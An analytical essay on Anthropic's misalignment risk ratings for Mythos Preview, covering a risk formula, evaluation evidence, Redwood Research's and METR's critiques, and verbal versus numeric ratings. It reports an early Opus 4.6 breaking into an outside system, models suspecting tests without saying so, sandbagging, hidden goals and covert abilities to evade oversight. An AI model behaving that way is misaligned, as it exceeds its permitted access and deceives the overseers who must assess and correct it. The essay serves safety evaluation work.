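For Mythos Preview, Anthropic separately assessed the risk that the model would attempt a harmful action and the risk that the attempt would succeed. In August it divided the risk further. For misalignment that arises by accident and acts through the eight pathways,

risk = risk from known misalignment + risk from unknown pervasive misalignment + risk from unknown context-dependent misalignment,

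and each of these terms is

probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

Misalignment counts as known if there is reason to think it probably exists, and as pervasive if it appears over a broad range of inputs. The claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August fill in the formula with words:

| Kind of misalignment | Before safeguards | Will safeguards prevent catastrophic harm? |
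|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Expected harm is low | Likely |

The formula is correct by definition, so all the uncertainty is in its terms. The third row is the hardest to support with tests. thezvi points out that the context could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it. The misalignment would then be context-dependent but could still affect most real use. Srivastava's theorem covers this situation, in which a clean test provides almost no information. Anthropic is less confident about this kind of misalignment than about the pervasive kind.

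Ratings in words are also awkward to combine. Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, such as a backdoor that someone plants in training, as "low". thezvi notes that the total risk therefore can't be lower than "low", whatever the other risks are.

### How much depends on observed behaviour

Two parts of the argument rest directly on models' observed behaviour. The first is experience with earlier models. If any of them had been coherently pursuing dangerous goals, Anthropic would expect to have seen warning signs during their long and varied use. The absence of such signs suggests that Anthropic's methods tend to produce models without these goals. Anthropic gave this argument less weight for Mythos Preview because the jump in ability from Opus 4.6 was larger than the jumps between earlier releases.

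This argument also depends on people noticing the signs. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into an outside system in January 2026, the month before Anthropic published its rating of that model. Anthropic did not discover this until August, because its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had left out the relevant set. The incident shows that serious misbehaviour could go unnoticed for seven months, though it does not show that Opus 4.6 had coherent goals of its own. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no further cases as severe.

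The other part is the alignment assessment, which includes simulated scenarios, trial use within the company and tests by outsiders. UK AISI found that Mythos Preview did not spontaneously try to sabotage safety research, but it tested only a limited number of scenarios. A developer who knows what an assessment measures may also unintentionally train the model towards it. According to thezvi, Claude raised this concern in its review of the August assessment, which Anthropic published with the report.

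Much of the support for claims that a model has limited abilities is also behavioural. Testers ask a model to keep a secret or to reason without showing its work, and observe that it does so badly. A model that did badly on purpose would produce the same result. Anthropic discusses this possibility, known as sandbagging, in its reports on Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

Training records provide evidence beyond the model's behaviour in tests. For the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic had Opus 4.5 inspect the tasks used in training and score how strongly each might reward seeking power or influence. No task scored above 18 out of 100, apart from a few for which the grading failed. The equivalent check for Mythos Preview also found nothing concerning. But Anthropic has not measured how well its wider review of training tasks works, and it knows some faulty tasks got through.

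Even a perfect review would have limits, because Anthropic expects only two of the five possible sources of misalignment it lists to leave signs in the later stages of training. These are rewarding bad behaviour directly and rewarding a mild fault that grows into a worse one. The other three are habits left over from the first stage of training, unintended lessons from data that looks harmless, and a model deliberately behaving well during training. Anthropic expects the first two of these three to be less severe, since it sees no reason why they would produce consistent, secretive goals. Other evidence has to rule out the third.

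Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, can provide some of that evidence. *Transformer*, a news site, reports in *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* that in about 29% of Mythos Preview's test transcripts, Anthropic's tools detected a suspicion of being tested that the model didn't express in its answers or written reasoning. If the model always behaved well when it had this suspicion, 1,000 clean transcripts would provide only as much evidence as about 710 in which it had no such suspicion. In February, Anthropic described its investigations of recent models' internals as limited, and used them as further reassurance rather than as the main support for its conclusion.

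Anthropic has also deliberately tried to create misaligned models. These models usually behaved badly in inconsistent ways, and those trained to lie tended to admit it when pressed. In one case, researchers needed intensive extra training to stop a model from confessing its hidden goal. These results suggest that small errors in ordinary training are unlikely to produce a model that schemes subtly, but the experiments used weaker models than Mythos Preview, and Anthropic says that this significantly limits its confidence.

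Many kinds of evidence help less if they share a weakness. Suppose an assessor gives a model a 10% chance of having dangerous goals, and 10% of models with such goals can hide them. A test catches 99% of those that cannot hide their goals and none of those that can. After a clean result, the probability that the model has dangerous goals falls from 10% to 1.2%. Two more clean tests with the same weakness reduce it only to 1.1%. If the three tests had failed independently, it would have fallen to about one in 7,000.

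In August, the first of Anthropic's claims was that its models lacked strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight without detection. According to thezvi, the company acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

### The April rating as a checkable claim

The rating for Mythos Preview can be compared with the six parts of a checkable claim.

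| Part | What the rating and its stated scope supply | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A misaligned action that significantly raises the risk of later serious harm | A way to tell afterwards whether it happened |
| Trial | No unit | A task, a session or a whole deployment |
| Input distribution | Heavy use inside Anthropic and by a few selected customers | The mix of tasks, and how it may change |
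| Exposure | No amount | A number of trials or a period |
| Ceiling | "Very low, but higher than for previous models" | A probability |
| Confidence level | Phrases such as "we believe" | A percentage |

With the gaps marked by letters, the claim might read:

*With C% confidence, the chance that Mythos Preview, during T months of use inside Anthropic and by selected customers, takes a misaligned action that raises the likelihood of a global catastrophe by at least half is at most p.*

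This version treats the whole deployment as one trial, which seems closest to what Anthropic means. Even with values for C, T and p, the claim could not be checked. If a model's sabotage raised the likelihood of a catastrophe from 2% to 3%, nobody could observe the change directly. Investigators might find the altered research or the hidden code, but they would then have to estimate how much it had raised the likelihood.

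Counting each deployment as one trial also leaves very few trials. Under the formula used to estimate the reliability of aircraft software from past successes, even ten earlier models with clean records would leave a one-in-twelve chance that the next one fails. A much lower estimate has to rest on the evidence about training, ability and safeguards. Counting each task as a trial would make the record far longer, but most of it would be routine work that offered no opportunity for serious sabotage.

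### Redwood Research's objection

In April, Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk. It argued that its assessment would probably have detected coherent misalignment. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that such assessments do not strongly rule it out. Redwood does not conclude that Mythos Preview was dangerous. In its view, models at that level seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe even before anyone assesses them, so the assessments are not yet critical.

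The two organisations can therefore agree that the risk is low and disagree about why. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of coherent misalignment before the assessment. If the assessment would catch 99% of such models, a clean result reduces the chance to about 0.02%. If it would catch only half, the chance is still about 1%. For a later model with a starting chance of 20%, a clean result would leave a chance of about 0.25% with the first assessment and 11% with the second. An unreliable assessment matters much more as the initial risk rises, and readers can't tell from the word "low" how much of the confidence came from the assessment.

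Anthropic defends its position mainly by claiming that current models are bad at hiding things. In its August report, it also lists reasons why this might be wrong: models may have stronger covert abilities than the company believes, and may recognise tests more often. Measuring how often the assessment catches models that researchers have deliberately misaligned would be a more direct defence. In *AuditBench*, the best tool identified the hidden behaviour in 58% of runs. However, Anthropic's assessments draw on far more evidence than one automated investigation, and most of the *AuditBench* behaviours were much narrower than a coherent plan to gain power.

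Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* makes a second criticism, about the risk that a model behaves well when its developer assesses it but later develops a harmful tendency in one part of its deployment, which then spreads to others. Redwood largely agrees with Anthropic's analysis of this risk for Mythos Preview, but objects that none of the later sections, including the overall assessment, mention it. If the report gave a numerical total, readers could check whether it included a risk discussed in an earlier section.

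### Words or numbers

The best argument for a verbal rating is that nobody has the data for a precise one. A review of training tasks, a scan of a model's internal activity and a test of computer security have no common unit, so any figure that combined them would rest largely on judgement. Readers might trust "0.03%" more than it deserved. The committee that wrote the aircraft software standard declined to put a number on remaining errors for a similar reason. Anthropic has also adjusted its rating in response to evidence, raising it after the incidents came to light.

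But a word can cover a very wide range of probabilities. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reports a personal estimate given in September 2026. That estimate is for a much wider event than misaligned actions by today's models, so it is not an upper bound on the risk from any of them. It can serve as a starting point for the footnote in the April report. If the likelihood of catastrophe is 10%, an action that raises it by half adds five percentage points. A model with a 1% chance of taking such an action would then add one in 2,000 to the probability of a global catastrophe, while a model with a one-in-a-million chance would add one in 20 million, and "very low" could describe either.

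It would help to assign probability ranges to the words, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does when it uses "very unlikely" for probabilities of at most 10%. Ranges would also make it easier to compare companies, which currently don't all publish the same kind of conclusion. Redwood Research says Meta's safety report on its Muse Spark model combines the evidence into an overall assessment of the risk of losing control, and rates the report notably better in this respect than xAI's document for Grok 4.1 or OpenAI's for GPT-5.5.

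A probability of catastrophe would still be almost impossible to check against outcomes. If Anthropic gave each of ten models a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and the true chance were one in 100, there would be a 90% chance that none of them did. Numbers would be more useful for the terms in Anthropic's formula that people can measure, such as the share of the model's work that a monitor covers and the share of planted sabotage that it catches. Anthropic could give the remaining terms as ranges and label them as judgements. If three terms were each uncertain by a factor of ten, their product could be uncertain by a factor of 1,000. A range that wide would be uncomfortable to publish, but it would be more informative than "low" and avoid false precision.

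Outside reviewers can check whether a rating follows from evidence that the public cannot see. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's reports since the 2025 pilot. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August section on misalignment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but made no redactions.

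METR had much more access for a separate review of the risks from AI that automates AI research, and it also gave its conclusion in words. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was "low". But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.
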